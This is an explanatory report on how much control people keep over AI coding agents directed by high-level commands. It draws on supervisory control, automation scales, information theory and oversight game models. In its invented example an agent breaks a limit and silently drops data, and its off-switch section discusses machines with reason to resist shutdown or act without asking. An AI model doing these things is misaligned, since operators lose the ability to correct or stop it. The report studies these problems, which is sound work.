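# Directing AI systems by high-level command: how much control human operators keep

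## Directing a system by high-level command

People direct many machines without choosing their movements. A pilot sets a heading and an altitude, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. An engineer in a chemical plant sets a target temperature, and a controller works the valves. Engineers have written about this arrangement since the 1960s. Coding agents have recently brought it to desk work. These programs, built on large language models, take a description of a task, plan an approach, run commands and change files across a whole software project. In each case the person hands over most of the detailed choices. Engineers have long asked how much control goes with those choices, and users of coding agents now face the same question.

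An invented exchange shows what the person and the agent each decide. Only the task comes from a real case. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents, and one developer was moving a blog to PostgreSQL, a common database system.

A developer tells an AI agent to move a blog to PostgreSQL, keep the web addresses of existing posts the same, and leave the login code alone. The agent reads the project and returns a plan to design the new tables, write a script that copies posts and comments across, rewrite the code that uses them, run the tests, and delete the old database. She approves everything except the deletion, because she wants to keep the old data until she has checked the new. Ten minutes into the work, she sees in the agent's activity log that the script stores publication dates as plain text, and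 tells the agent to use proper timestamps. It changes the script and carries on. Later a test of the login page fails, and the agent opens the login code to repair it. She presses the stop key, fixes the fault herself in two lines, and lets the agent finish.

The developer set a goal and two limits, and gave one veto, one correction and one order to stop. The agent decided nearly everything else, including the layout of the tables, the order of the copying and how to write several hundred lines of code. It also settled a question that neither of them had raised, though the developer would probably have had an opinion on it. The new tables required an author for every comment, so the script left out some old comments from readers who had since closed their accounts.

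The developer is the operator, the person who directs a running system. Pilots are also operators, as are remote assistants who help driverless cars past obstacles, but the term doesn't include the company that built or deployed the system. The developer's messages are high-level commands, which state a goal, plan, limit, correction or permission and leave the detailed actions to the system. This arrangement is called supervisory control, in which a person plans, instructs, monitors and intervenes while an automated system carries out the actions.

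The term "supervisory control" comes from office life. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, explain it by analogy with a supervisor who gives staff general directives. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report back with summaries of the results. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

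They also separate a strict sense of the term from a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer has its own sensors and effectors and responds to new information under a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. In the broad sense, it may only translate commands into detailed actions, with no feedback from the results. A coding agent that runs tests, reads the failures and tries again fits the strict sense. The developer's agent went into the login code without being told to, in response to a test result she had not foreseen. Sheridan and Hennessy note that the supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of system she has, because she sees and acts only through the computer.

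### Sheridan's five stages

Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, divided the supervisor's work into five stages: plan, teach (which Sheridan and Hennessy call "instructing"), monitor, intervene and learn. The blog migration goes through all five.

Planning means deciding what the computer should do automatically and when it should stop, as the developer did when she chose PostgreSQL and ruled out changes to the login code. Teaching means putting the plan into a form the computer can execute, which she did by typing the opening message and striking out the deletion. Monitoring means watching the automation and making small adjustments while it runs, as she did with the dates. Intervening means interrupting the automatic process, either to stop one task and start another or to take over by hand, and she did both. Learning means applying what the supervisor took from the episode to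 the next round of planning. For example, she might later add a line to the project's standing instructions telling any agent to report a failed login test and leave the code alone.

The stages form three loops that run at different speeds. While monitoring, the operator alternates quickly between watching and adjusting. More slowly, she intervenes and then gives the system new instructions. Only at long intervals does she use what she has learned to revise her plans. How closely she watches depends on how much she trusts the system. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that her perception of its trustworthiness governs her behaviour, whether or not that perception is accurate.

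Sheridan had autopilots and industrial robots in mind. Park and colleagues asked how well his stages describe work with coding agents. Each developer brought a task of about 40 minutes, thought aloud while doing it, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. Much of Sheridan's scheme still applied, with some changes. Initial teaching mostly became part of planning, because an agent can act directly on a plan in ordinary language; one developer said that "the planning itself was the teaching". Later, developers taught the agent by correcting it. They also described a waiting stage, in which they left the agent running and planned another task or watched YouTube. They treated reviewing finished work as a separate stage, whereas Sheridan had counted it as part of monitoring.

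The same researchers then applied their scheme to 102 discussion threads on Reddit. In a random sample of 30 of these threads, they marked 1,114 excerpts about supervision, of which 366 concerned review, 74 waiting and 73 monitoring. The counts don't measure how developers spend their time, because the researchers chose the 102 threads that had the most material about supervision, and people may write most about what annoys them. But the counts do suggest that much of the checking now happens after the agent has finished. This works for a change to a file, which the developer can reject, but much less well for the deletion of a database.

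### Levels of automation

The stages describe what the operator does, but not how much the machine does. The best-known way to measure the machine's share is the ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Until then, people had tended to speak of a system as either automated or not.

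The developer and the agent could handle the deletion of the old database at any level of the scale. At level 1 the developer decides and acts alone. At level 2 the agent lists the options, and at level 3 it narrows them down. At level 4 it recommends deletion, but she can choose something else. At level 5 it deletes the database if she approves, and at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto the deletion before going ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for her. It always tells her afterwards at level 7, only if she asks at level 8, and only if it judges that she should know at level 9. At level 10 it decides and acts entirely by itself. Researchers still grade machines this way. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic review, uses a similar ten-point scale for farm robots.

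People usually describe the difference between levels 5 and 6 as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human is in the loop when the system must wait for that person's decision before it acts, and on the loop when the system acts unless the person steps in. The operator can prevent the deletion at either level, but if she is at lunch and doesn't respond, the system keeps the database at level 5 and deletes it at level 6. Coding agents put the operator in the loop through permission prompts, which are requests to approve one specific action before the agent takes it. Being in the loop guarantees her only the chance to refuse, since people who approve an agent's actions can miss the dangerous ones.

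Each step up a single scale of automation moves some control from the person to the machine, so the scale cannot describe a system that does more of the work while the person loses no control. It also assigns one number to a system that may be highly automated in one respect and hardly at all in another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this second problem by splitting the machine's work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Together, the four levels describe how much of this work the machine does, which can be called the degree of automation.

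A coding agent that must ask before every change to a file sits at level 5 on the 1978 scale, which sounds moderate, but only the last of the four functions, action, requires the operator's approval. By the time the agent asks, it has already chosen which files to read, worked out which code depends on the old database and settled on a design. Unless the operator opens the files herself, she must judge the proposal using only information that the agent gathered and sorted.

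Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They argued that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* describes the procedure. The designer picks a level of automation for one function and considers the likely drawbacks for the person, including mental workload, complacency, poorer awareness of the situation and loss of skill. If the drawbacks are too great, the designer adjusts the level. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious a bad outcome would be, and repeats these steps for the other functions.

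### The role left to the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. It distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the role the user still has.

| Role of the user | Who plans and does the work | Control left to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on demand | Full control of the workflow; the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves its suggestion |
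| Collaborator | Both plan and both work, often in parallel | Editing the plan and the agent's output; taking over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | The agent, which asks the user for preferences and expertise | Commenting, requesting changes and pausing the agent; possibly no means of taking over |
| Approver | The agent, which turns to the user when it is blocked or needs consent | Naming in advance the actions that need approval; approving or refusing; supplying or withholding passwords |
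| Observer | The agent alone | Reading the activity log; an emergency off-switch |

Their "operator" is narrower than the word as defined above, which covers the human user in all five rows.

Feng and colleagues' running example shows how a user's role as consultant differs from the role of approver. The user asks an agent for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. If the user is a consultant, the agent may ask what they want from the report. If the user is an approver, the agent has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks for a yes or no. If the user says no, it offers other formats. Both users have a say over the format, but only the consultant can state a preference before the agent narrows the options.

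Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can set up a very capable agent to consult its user at every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. The developer with the blog could edit the plan and take over the code, as a collaborator can, but for most of the hour she acted as a consultant. The table therefore shows how much control a design permits, and an operator may use much less.

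### The argument for control and its four conditions

The case that an operator keeps control while the machine does the work rests on how people already run large undertakings. A ship's captain orders a course and speed without needing to touch the wheel. The head of a firm sets a budget and a direction without meeting most of the people who carry them out. A general commands an army through orders that leave nearly every step to others. People still consider the captain, not the helmsman, to be in control of the ship. If control required choosing each action, no one could control a large ship, firm or army.

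Both engineers and armies took the comparison with command seriously from early on. *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) reported that the US Army alone had 70 automated or computer-aided systems in concept development.

One can go further and argue that delegation gives the operator more control than doing the work by hand. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that a supervisor of a complex system cannot follow all the events in it at once, and may be unable to take in everything relevant to a decision even when all the information is available. An operator who attends to valves or the names of database columns has less attention left for the goal and for the few choices that could do real harm. A developer who writes every line herself, for example, may well be slower to notice that the whole design is wrong.

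Control may even require subordinates to use discretion. Sheridan and Hennessy conjecture that the risk of losing control through an inappropriate action grows as the chain of command lengthens, as its span widens and as effects take longer to appear, unless subordinates exercise local control by interpreting global commands. For example, a helmsman who followed an order to the letter by holding the wheel at a fixed angle, ignoring the current, would miss the course. On this view, an agent that fills in what its operator left unsaid helps make command possible. Sheridan and Hennessy offer no data, though their conjecture matches common experience of organisations.

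Automated systems have also become more like human staff. The operator of a 1984 control system dealt with unusual situations herself, because engineers believed that people handled them far better than any computer-based optimal control. A coding agent receives a goal and works out much of the method, including how to respond to surprises. Its operator therefore hands over decisions about unusual situations that the earlier operator kept.

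But the captain has more than a right to give orders. The helmsman understands the orders and obeys them, and the captain can see the compass and usually has time to countermand an order before the ship runs aground. Without these things, the captain would keep the title but have little influence on where the ship went. The argument for control therefore depends on four conditions. This breakdown is the report's own. Sheridan's stages list what a supervisor does, while the conditions list what must hold for those activities to give the supervisor control.

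The first is expression, meaning that the operator can say what she wants in enough detail to rule out results she would reject. She does not have to say it all at once, because corrections made partway through also count.

Compliance means that the system does what she said. It covers limits and vetoes as well as goals. The agent in the exchange met the goal but broke a limit when it opened the login code.

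Awareness is the operator's ability to notice when the system departs from what she wants, either by breaking an instruction or by making a choice that no instruction covered. She noticed the dates because she happened to look at the log at the right moment.

Intervention is the ability to change or stop the system's actions in time. How much time operators have depends on the action. They can wait until the evening to fix a bad edit to a file, but they have to stop the deletion of a database with no backup before it happens.

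The conditions can partly make up for one another. If expression and compliance were perfect, the operator would have little need to watch. If they are poor, she can still get the result she wants by noticing faults and correcting them, but the time this takes may cancel the benefit of delegating. Awareness and intervention cannot replace each other, since a stop key is useless to someone who sees no reason to press it. Intervention also depends on compliance, because a correction is itself a command and even a stop has to take effect.

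None of the four caught the lost comments in the exchange. The developer had expressed no wish about the comments, so the agent had nothing to comply with. She saw no mention of them in the part of the log she read, so she never used her power to step in.

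## How much of the behaviour a short command can settle

The developer who moved her blog to PostgreSQL sent a few short messages, and the agent wrote several hundred lines of code. We can compare the two amounts using information theory, the mathematics of communication. It puts an upper limit on how much of a system's behaviour a command can determine, even when the system obeys perfectly.

### Counting choices in bits

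Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about which of several possibilities will occur. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Eight equally likely actions have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers, each halving the options, are enough to single one out. In general, n equally likely possibilities have an entropy of log₂ n bits. When some possibilities are likelier than others, the formula is

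H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the total is lower, because an observer can make a good guess. If an agent runs the tests before reporting back nine times in ten, the uncertainty about whether it will do so this time is 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) defines it. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ReSteer*, use it to measure how far an instruction in ordinary language affects what a robot does. They write A for the action, L for the instruction and S for the state, meaning the situation the robot is in:

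I(A; L | S = s) = H(A | S = s) − H(A | S = s, L)

On the right, H(A | S = s) is the uncertainty about the action for someone who can see the situation but hasn't heard the instruction. H(A | S = s, L) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once they have heard it. The difference is how much uncertainty the instruction removes.

Suppose a two-armed robot can pick up a bowl, a cup, a plate or a spoon with either arm. That makes eight possible actions, all equally likely to someone who hasn't heard the instruction. "Pick up the bowl" leaves two of them, left arm or right. The uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1, so the instruction settles 2 bits and the robot settles the last. The instruction settles nothing if the robot picks up the bowl with its left arm whatever anyone says, because there was no uncertainty to remove, or if it picks at random among all eight actions regardless of the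 words.

A robot can respond to instructions in one state but not in another. Chen and colleagues describe a robot that is moving towards an oven when its user tells it to put a bowl in the sink. It closes the oven instead, although it can do either task when asked from the start. The researchers trace the fault to the training data. People usually record demonstrations of each task separately, under a single instruction. Once the arm is on its way to the oven, its position is enough to predict the next movement, so a robot can learn to copy the demonstrations without using the words. Chen and colleagues call such states "instruction-blind".

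A low value of I(A; L | S) rules out steering, since a robot that can switch between two tasks must act differently under the two instructions. But a high value doesn't guarantee that the robot obeys, because a robot that fetched the cup whenever someone asked for the bowl, and the bowl whenever someone asked for the cup, would score as well as an obedient one. The measure is still a useful guide in practice, since it correlated with success at switching tasks (r = 0.74) across the models that Chen and colleagues tested.

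### The count for a whole task

The same arithmetic applies to a whole task. Suppose an operator picks one of ten equally likely commands, and the system then takes 200 steps, each with a free choice between two options that are equally likely as far as she can tell. Her command carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while the 200 choices carry 200 bits. According to *Computational Mechanics*, a controller can reduce the uncertainty in whatever it controls by at most the entropy of the control variable. So the command fixes at most about 3.3 of the 200 bits, less than 2 per cent. The system's defaults and its surroundings, such as the files it finds, fix the rest.

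People can type whatever they like to a coding agent, so they aren't limited to ten commands. Even a longer message, though, leaves most of the program unspecified. The developer's opening request ran to about 90 letters, or 180 bits at 2 bits a letter, which is a high estimate for English. If each of 300 lines of code involved ten binary choices, the program would involve 3,000. The request could then settle 6 per cent of them, and only if every letter helped specify the program.

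### The law of requisite variety

So far the operator has sent one command and then left the system alone. Operators also respond to what happens, and the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out a limit on the control this gives them, which he presents as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A player called D, for disturbance, picks a row of a table. A player called R, for regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet.

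| | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D plays 1 | b | a | c |
| D plays 2 | a | c | b |
| D plays 3 | c | b | a |

If R wants the outcome a, R can always get it, by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Take away column γ, and R can no longer get a when D plays 3, so at least two different outcomes will occur once D has used every row. With only one column left, all three occur and D decides everything. Ashby proved that if no column contains the same letter twice, R can at best divide the number of outcomes by the number of moves R has. In entropies, this becomes the law of requisite variety:

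H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(regulator)

The law holds on the condition that, when the regulator's move is fixed, the outcome varies at least as much as the disturbance. The rule about repeated letters guarantees this in the table. The outcome's entropy can fall all the way to the minimum only if the disturbance fully determines the regulator's move. A regulator who has many moves but chooses among them at random does no good. The fuller version of the law makes this explicit:

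H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − [H(regulator) − H(regulator | disturbance)]

*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) points out that the expression in brackets is the mutual information between regulator and disturbance. An operator with a stop key, an undo command and full editing rights can intervene in many ways. But if she doesn't know what has gone wrong, her actions share no information with the disturbance, and they cannot bring the outcome's entropy below that of the disturbance.

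Many situations don't meet the law's condition, because something other than the regulator absorbs part of the disturbance. A tortoise's shell does this for the tortoise, and a daily backup does it for a database. Ashby accounts for this buffering by subtracting a further term, K, from the minimum. In *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Joslyn warn that people often quote a stronger version, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. That version ignores K and is false in general. For example, a bacterium looking for food copes with a complicated world even though it can only increase or decrease its random movements.

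What one counts as a disturbance also matters. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls this the key assumption in any real application of the law. An operator who cares only whether the tests pass faces far fewer relevant disturbances than one who cares how every line reads.

Ashby's law of requisite variety gives a rough idea of how little one person can regulate directly. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day. Even with perfect intelligence about the enemy, his 360,000 bits of orders would match less than 4 per cent of the enemy's 10 million. Ashby also applied the law to Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly said to be total. He concluded that Hitler's power to regulate the country amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no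 more", though he said the future would have to test whether this was true.

### When a few bits are enough

One objection is that bits don't measure importance. When the developer struck the deletion out of the plan, she made a yes-or-no decision of at most one bit, but it saved the only copy of the comments that the script later left out. A remote assistant's one-word answer can decide whether a driverless car goes ahead. An agent's choice of variable names, however, may take hundreds of bits, even though its operator would have accepted almost any names.

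Ashby himself supplies the best version of this objection. He adds a controller, C, to the game. C names the target, and R must obey. If C asks for a, R plays whatever move produces a, and if C then asks for b, R produces b. C sends only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, for each choice of target and never looks at D's moves. Yet C has complete control over the outcome, because R is a perfect regulator.

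A ship's captain is in C's position. Ordering one of 360 headings takes 8.5 bits. Ashby supposes that a ship's wheel can take one of fifty positions each second, so the helmsman's steering can carry up to 5.6 bits a second, or about 20,000 bits an hour. Much of that is used to correct for gusts and currents, which don't matter to the captain as long as the ship holds its course. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) makes the general point that Ashby's law treats all distinctions as if they were of the same scale, whereas a large-scale controller need not respond to microscopic changes in its environment.

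So the 2 per cent does not measure the operator's share of control. But C has complete control only if the list of targets covers everything C cares about and R understands each target as C does. In the table, the outcome consists only of the three letters. In the migration, the agent treated a blog without some of its old comments as successfully moved, and the developer would probably have disagreed.

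A command therefore needs to carry less information when the system can already predict more of what the operator wants. Suppose that five of the 200 choices matter to her. Her wishes about them can form 32 patterns, and ten commands can pick out ten of these. If the system cannot predict her wishes at all, they have an entropy of 5 bits, and the ten commands cover 31 per cent of cases. If it would guess each wish correctly nine times in ten, the entropy falls to 2.3 bits, and ten commands assigned to the ten likeliest patterns cover about 95 per cent of cases. The improvement comes entirely from the shared understanding, since the commands are no longer than before.

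For a coding agent, much of that understanding comes from the company that trained it. Ashby explains amplification with the example of a crane driver, whose effort on the handle does not directly lift the load. He thought regulation could be amplified in a similar way, because one regulator can build another with more capacity than its own. A short command is similar to the crane's handle, but an agent adds decisions about the work, whereas a crane's motor adds only power. When those decisions happen to suit the operator, she gets a result she wants but did not choose.

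### What corrections add

An operator can settle more of the behaviour by sending more messages. Each further choice among ten commands adds at most 3.3 bits, so an opening command and ten corrections could settle about 37 of the 200 bits. A correction adds the full amount only if nobody could have predicted it from the earlier messages. Repeating an instruction to use PostgreSQL adds nothing if the agent is already using it.

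Corrections also use those bits efficiently, because the operator can skip whatever the system got right. Dictating all 200 binary choices in advance takes 200 bits. Identifying one wrong choice among the 200 takes about 7.6 bits, and this also corrects it, since there are only two options. Correcting three errors takes about 23 bits. But the operator has to find the errors first, so she has to take in far more information than she sends.

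Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without observing the system. In their simplest example, the system is in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely, flipping the system without observing it leaves the uncertainty unchanged, but a controller that observes the state first can put the system in state 0 every time.

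Checking the log isn't always necessary. If the developer had asked for proper timestamps in her opening message, the agent would have needed no correction. But she would have had to think of that and every other detail that might go wrong. She learned from the log which instruction was worth sending.

Questions from the system can also help, if they divide the options well. Ashby imagines searching for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. At one question a second, with each answer ruling out half the remaining atoms, the search takes just over four minutes. Likewise, 20 well-chosen questions about a program's design could distinguish a million versions of it. Permission prompts are usually much less informative. If the operator says yes 19 times in 20, each answer provides only 0.29 bits on average, although the one refusal may matter a great deal.

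Even in a long exchange, a user may not be able to get every result from a model. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (*GenCtrl*, 2026) treat a conversation with a generative model as a control process and estimate which outputs a user can get it to produce. They found controllability "surprisingly fragile" and highly dependent on the experimental setting.

### Two reasons for a disappointing result

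An operator may get a poor result because the system couldn't have produced a better one, or because she failed to steer it to the better one. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two. They give each possible output a score, r, for how well it meets the user's wishes. X is the set of all possible outputs, S is the set that the model can produce, and h is the output that the user actually ends up with. If best(X) and best(S) are the highest scores in each set, then

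best(X) − r(h) = [best(X) − best(S)] + [best(S) − r(h)]

The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. Suppose three agents attempt the migration, and the developer would give a perfect result 10 points.

| Agent | Best it can produce | What she gets | Producibility gap | Steerability gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capable, fairly easy to steer | 9 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
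| Produces the same result every time | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Can produce anything, hard to steer | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

The agent with only one possible result has no steerability gap, and Vafa and colleagues note that anyone can make a model perfectly steerable by restricting it this way. The agent that can produce anything serves the operator worst. The lost comments are part of the steerability gap because an agent that can copy most of the comments could have copied the rest, and a more capable agent might have lost them too.

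Unlike the bit counts, the steerability gap weighs each difference by how much the user cares about it. But the gap can be zero even when she has no influence. If an agent can produce only one result, she gets the same thing whatever she types, so her instructions settle 0 bits. Conversely, the robot that confuses cups and bowls leaves a gap even though her instruction settles which object it picks up, because she gets the wrong one. The size of the gap also depends on the user's skill, although in Vafa and colleagues' tests five attempts at steering an image model brought little improvement. Practice would help with the confused robot, because once she noticed the mistake she could ask for the cup whenever she wanted the bowl.

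## When handing over the decision is worth it

The developer could not have specified most of what her agent did, but she could choose which decisions to leave to it. She let the agent design the tables and kept the deletion of the old database for herself. Managers face the same choice with employees who know a project better than they do, and economists have worked out what a manager loses by giving up the final decision. Researchers in AI and robotics have since modelled machines that can ask before they act, and people who direct several machines at once. Each model gives a clear answer if its assumptions hold about what the two sides want and how well the person judges.

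### The right to decide and the power to decide

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority from real authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide or overrule. Real authority is actual influence over the decision, and it depends on who has the relevant information. Top executives, for example, have the right to reject projects their divisions propose, but often rubber-stamp them.

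Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal, such as a manager, and an agent, such as an employee. Here the operator can be the principal and the AI system the agent. Several projects are possible, and they look alike until someone investigates. At least one would do enough harm that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. The operator has probability E of learning what all the projects are worth, and the system has probability e. The operator's best project is worth B to her, and the project the system would choose is worth αB to her on average. Aghion and Tirole call α "congruence", and it measures how close the two sides' aims are.

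If the operator has the right to decide, she picks her best project whenever she knows which one it is. When only the system knows, she accepts its proposal, because αB is better than nothing. Leaving out the cost of investigating, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

If the system has the right, it makes its own choice whenever it has the information, and takes her suggestion when only she has it. She can then expect

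eαB + (1 − e)EB

Suppose the operator has the information one time in ten and the system has it nine times in ten, the system's choice is worth 0.9 of her best choice, and B is 1.

| Who has the information | How often | Her payoff if she keeps the right | Her payoff if the system has it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 9% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Only the operator | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Only the system | 81% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
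| Neither | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.829 | 0.82 |

The system effectively makes the decision in 81% of cases, even though the operator could overrule it in all of them. Giving up the right to overrule it leaves her only 0.009 worse off, because doing so changes the outcome only when she and the system both have the information.

Aghion and Tirole argue that managers may still gain by giving up the right to overrule, because employees put less effort into investigating when their boss may overrule them. In the example, if the operator's own chance of having the information stayed the same, the system's chance would only have to rise from 90% to a little over 91% to make up for her loss. But this reason applies poorly to software, since a coding agent has no obvious motive to read fewer files just because its user might reject the result. So an operator has little to gain by giving up the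 right to overrule, even if she seldom uses it.

The developer can lose real authority without giving up any right. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with many subordinates learns less about each one's work, and that urgency makes her more likely to approve a proposal after a quick look. If the developer ran several agents and her chance of having the information about each fell from 10% to 2%, each agent would effectively make the choice in 88% of cases. Subordinates may also withhold information. In the model, a subordinate gains from a better-informed superior only if the share of its benefit that it keeps when she chooses exceeds its own chance of having the information. An agent with a 90% chance would need aims very close to hers.

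Aghion and Tirole describe an option between keeping the decision and handing it over, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate starts work without asking, and the superior reviews it later and reverses it only if the harm outweighs the trouble of undoing it. Developers work this way when they let an agent run and then review its changes, but the approach suits only actions that are easy to undo.

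These results all require the system's aims to be fairly close to the operator's. Suppose instead that the system's choice is harmful, worth −0.5 to the operator. If she keeps the right to overrule the system and knows about the conflict, she refuses everything she can't check and gets 0.1 on average. If she hands over that right, she gets −0.44. But keeping the right gives her little protection if she still believes that the system's aims match hers, because she goes on approving its proposals and gets about −0.31.

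Whether the operator should keep the right to overrule the system also depends on her judgement. In the model, an operator who has investigated successfully knows exactly what each project is worth. But if the choice she feels sure of is worth only 0.8, less than the system's 0.9, overruling makes the outcome worse, and she gets 0.809 with the right to overrule and 0.818 without it.

The average of 0.9 may also include rare disasters. In 99 cases out of 100, the system's choice could be worth 1, and in the other it could be worth −9. If the operator can recognise and refuse only those disasters, the right to overrule is worth 0.081 to her, nine times as much as before. This is a good reason to keep a veto over a few recognisable kinds of action, such as deletions, and leave the rest to the system.

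### What a veto is worth

A veto is useful only if the system lets the operator use it. A machine with a fixed goal generally has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would instead have a reason to leave the switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims only to maximize the human's payoff, and she knows U.

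Waiting gains the robot

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E now stands for an average and π(U) is the probability that the human permits an action of value U. The last term is what the robot can get without her, by acting or by switching itself off, whichever is better.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting alone yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If it waits for a human who permits every good action and stops every bad one, the average rises to 0.8 × 10 = 8. Waiting helps even though the robot already believes the action is probably good, because it can infer from a refusal that the action is bad. It could infer nothing from an interruption unrelated to the action's value. If lightning, rather than a human, stopped the robot at random half the time, the average would fall to 0.5 × 4 = 2.

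Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide whether the robot should act is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value learns nothing from the human's decision, so any chance that the human will make a mistake is a reason not to wait.

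Real reviewers make mistakes, and the same formula shows how many they can make before review does more harm than good.

| Reviewer | Good actions permitted | Bad actions stopped | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 100% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 8.0 |
| Lenient | 97% | 14% | 4.3 |
| Lenient, with more false alarms | 90% | 14% | 3.8 |
| Strict | 62% | 73% | 3.9 |

With these stakes, each percentage point of bad actions stopped adds 0.04 and each point of good actions refused subtracts 0.08. A reviewer therefore helps only if she stops bad actions at more than twice the rate she stops good ones. The lenient reviewer misses most of the bad actions but is still slightly better than no reviewer. The strict reviewer catches nearly three quarters of the bad actions but refuses so many good ones that the robot would do better without her. The strict reviewer's row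 follows a formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use for a human who makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. Experiments are needed to determine which row real reviewers resemble.

Their own example of poor judgement is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, since it's clear what the car ought to do and the child couldn't tell a real fault from a harmless one. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting becomes

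Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is how quickly the human becomes more likely to permit the action as its value increases, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. Waiting for her decision is worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and her decisions closely follow the action's value. In the toddler example, the robot has little uncertainty and the child's decisions depend only weakly on the action's value.

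Designers can't solve the problem by making a machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty gives the machine more reason to wait but reduces the value it produces, and that the loss is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from.

The game also has no penalty for asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) applies one penalty when the AI asks and another when the human checks. In the example above, the lenient reviewer adds 0.32 to the average payoff, so her review is worthwhile only if the two penalties total less than that. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps. There the AI learns from its rewards when to ask, so how readily it asks depends on how well those rewards reflect the danger.

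The original game and its proofs give a robot no reason to wait if its aims differ from the human's. Suppose such a robot would gain 10 from the action regardless of its effect on the human. Waiting for a perfect reviewer would get it only 8, so it would act without asking. A reviewer with better judgement would stop more bad actions, so the robot would lose more by asking.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

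The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, but an operator rarely does, because the agent has read files she hasn't opened. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when both sides have private information. It still assumes shared aims, a rational human and free feedback.

In one example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant obtains some code and can tell whether it is legacy code (written for 1.0) or modern code (written for 2.0). All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code has a value of 0.

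| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying whether its code is legacy or modern, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the user answers the same way and the average payoff rises to 7/4. So the assistant should sometimes act without permission, even when the user is rational and the two have identical aims.

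Part of the trouble is that the assistant doesn't tell her which kind of code it has. If it did, she would approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone with no loss. A permission prompt is therefore more useful when it describes the action in terms the operator can check against what she knows than when it asks only for a yes or no.

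Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or letting the human and the machine exchange limited messages, can make it optimal for the machine to ask less often. Neither change lowers the average payoff, but either can work against a designer who wants the machine to defer.

### How many systems one person can direct

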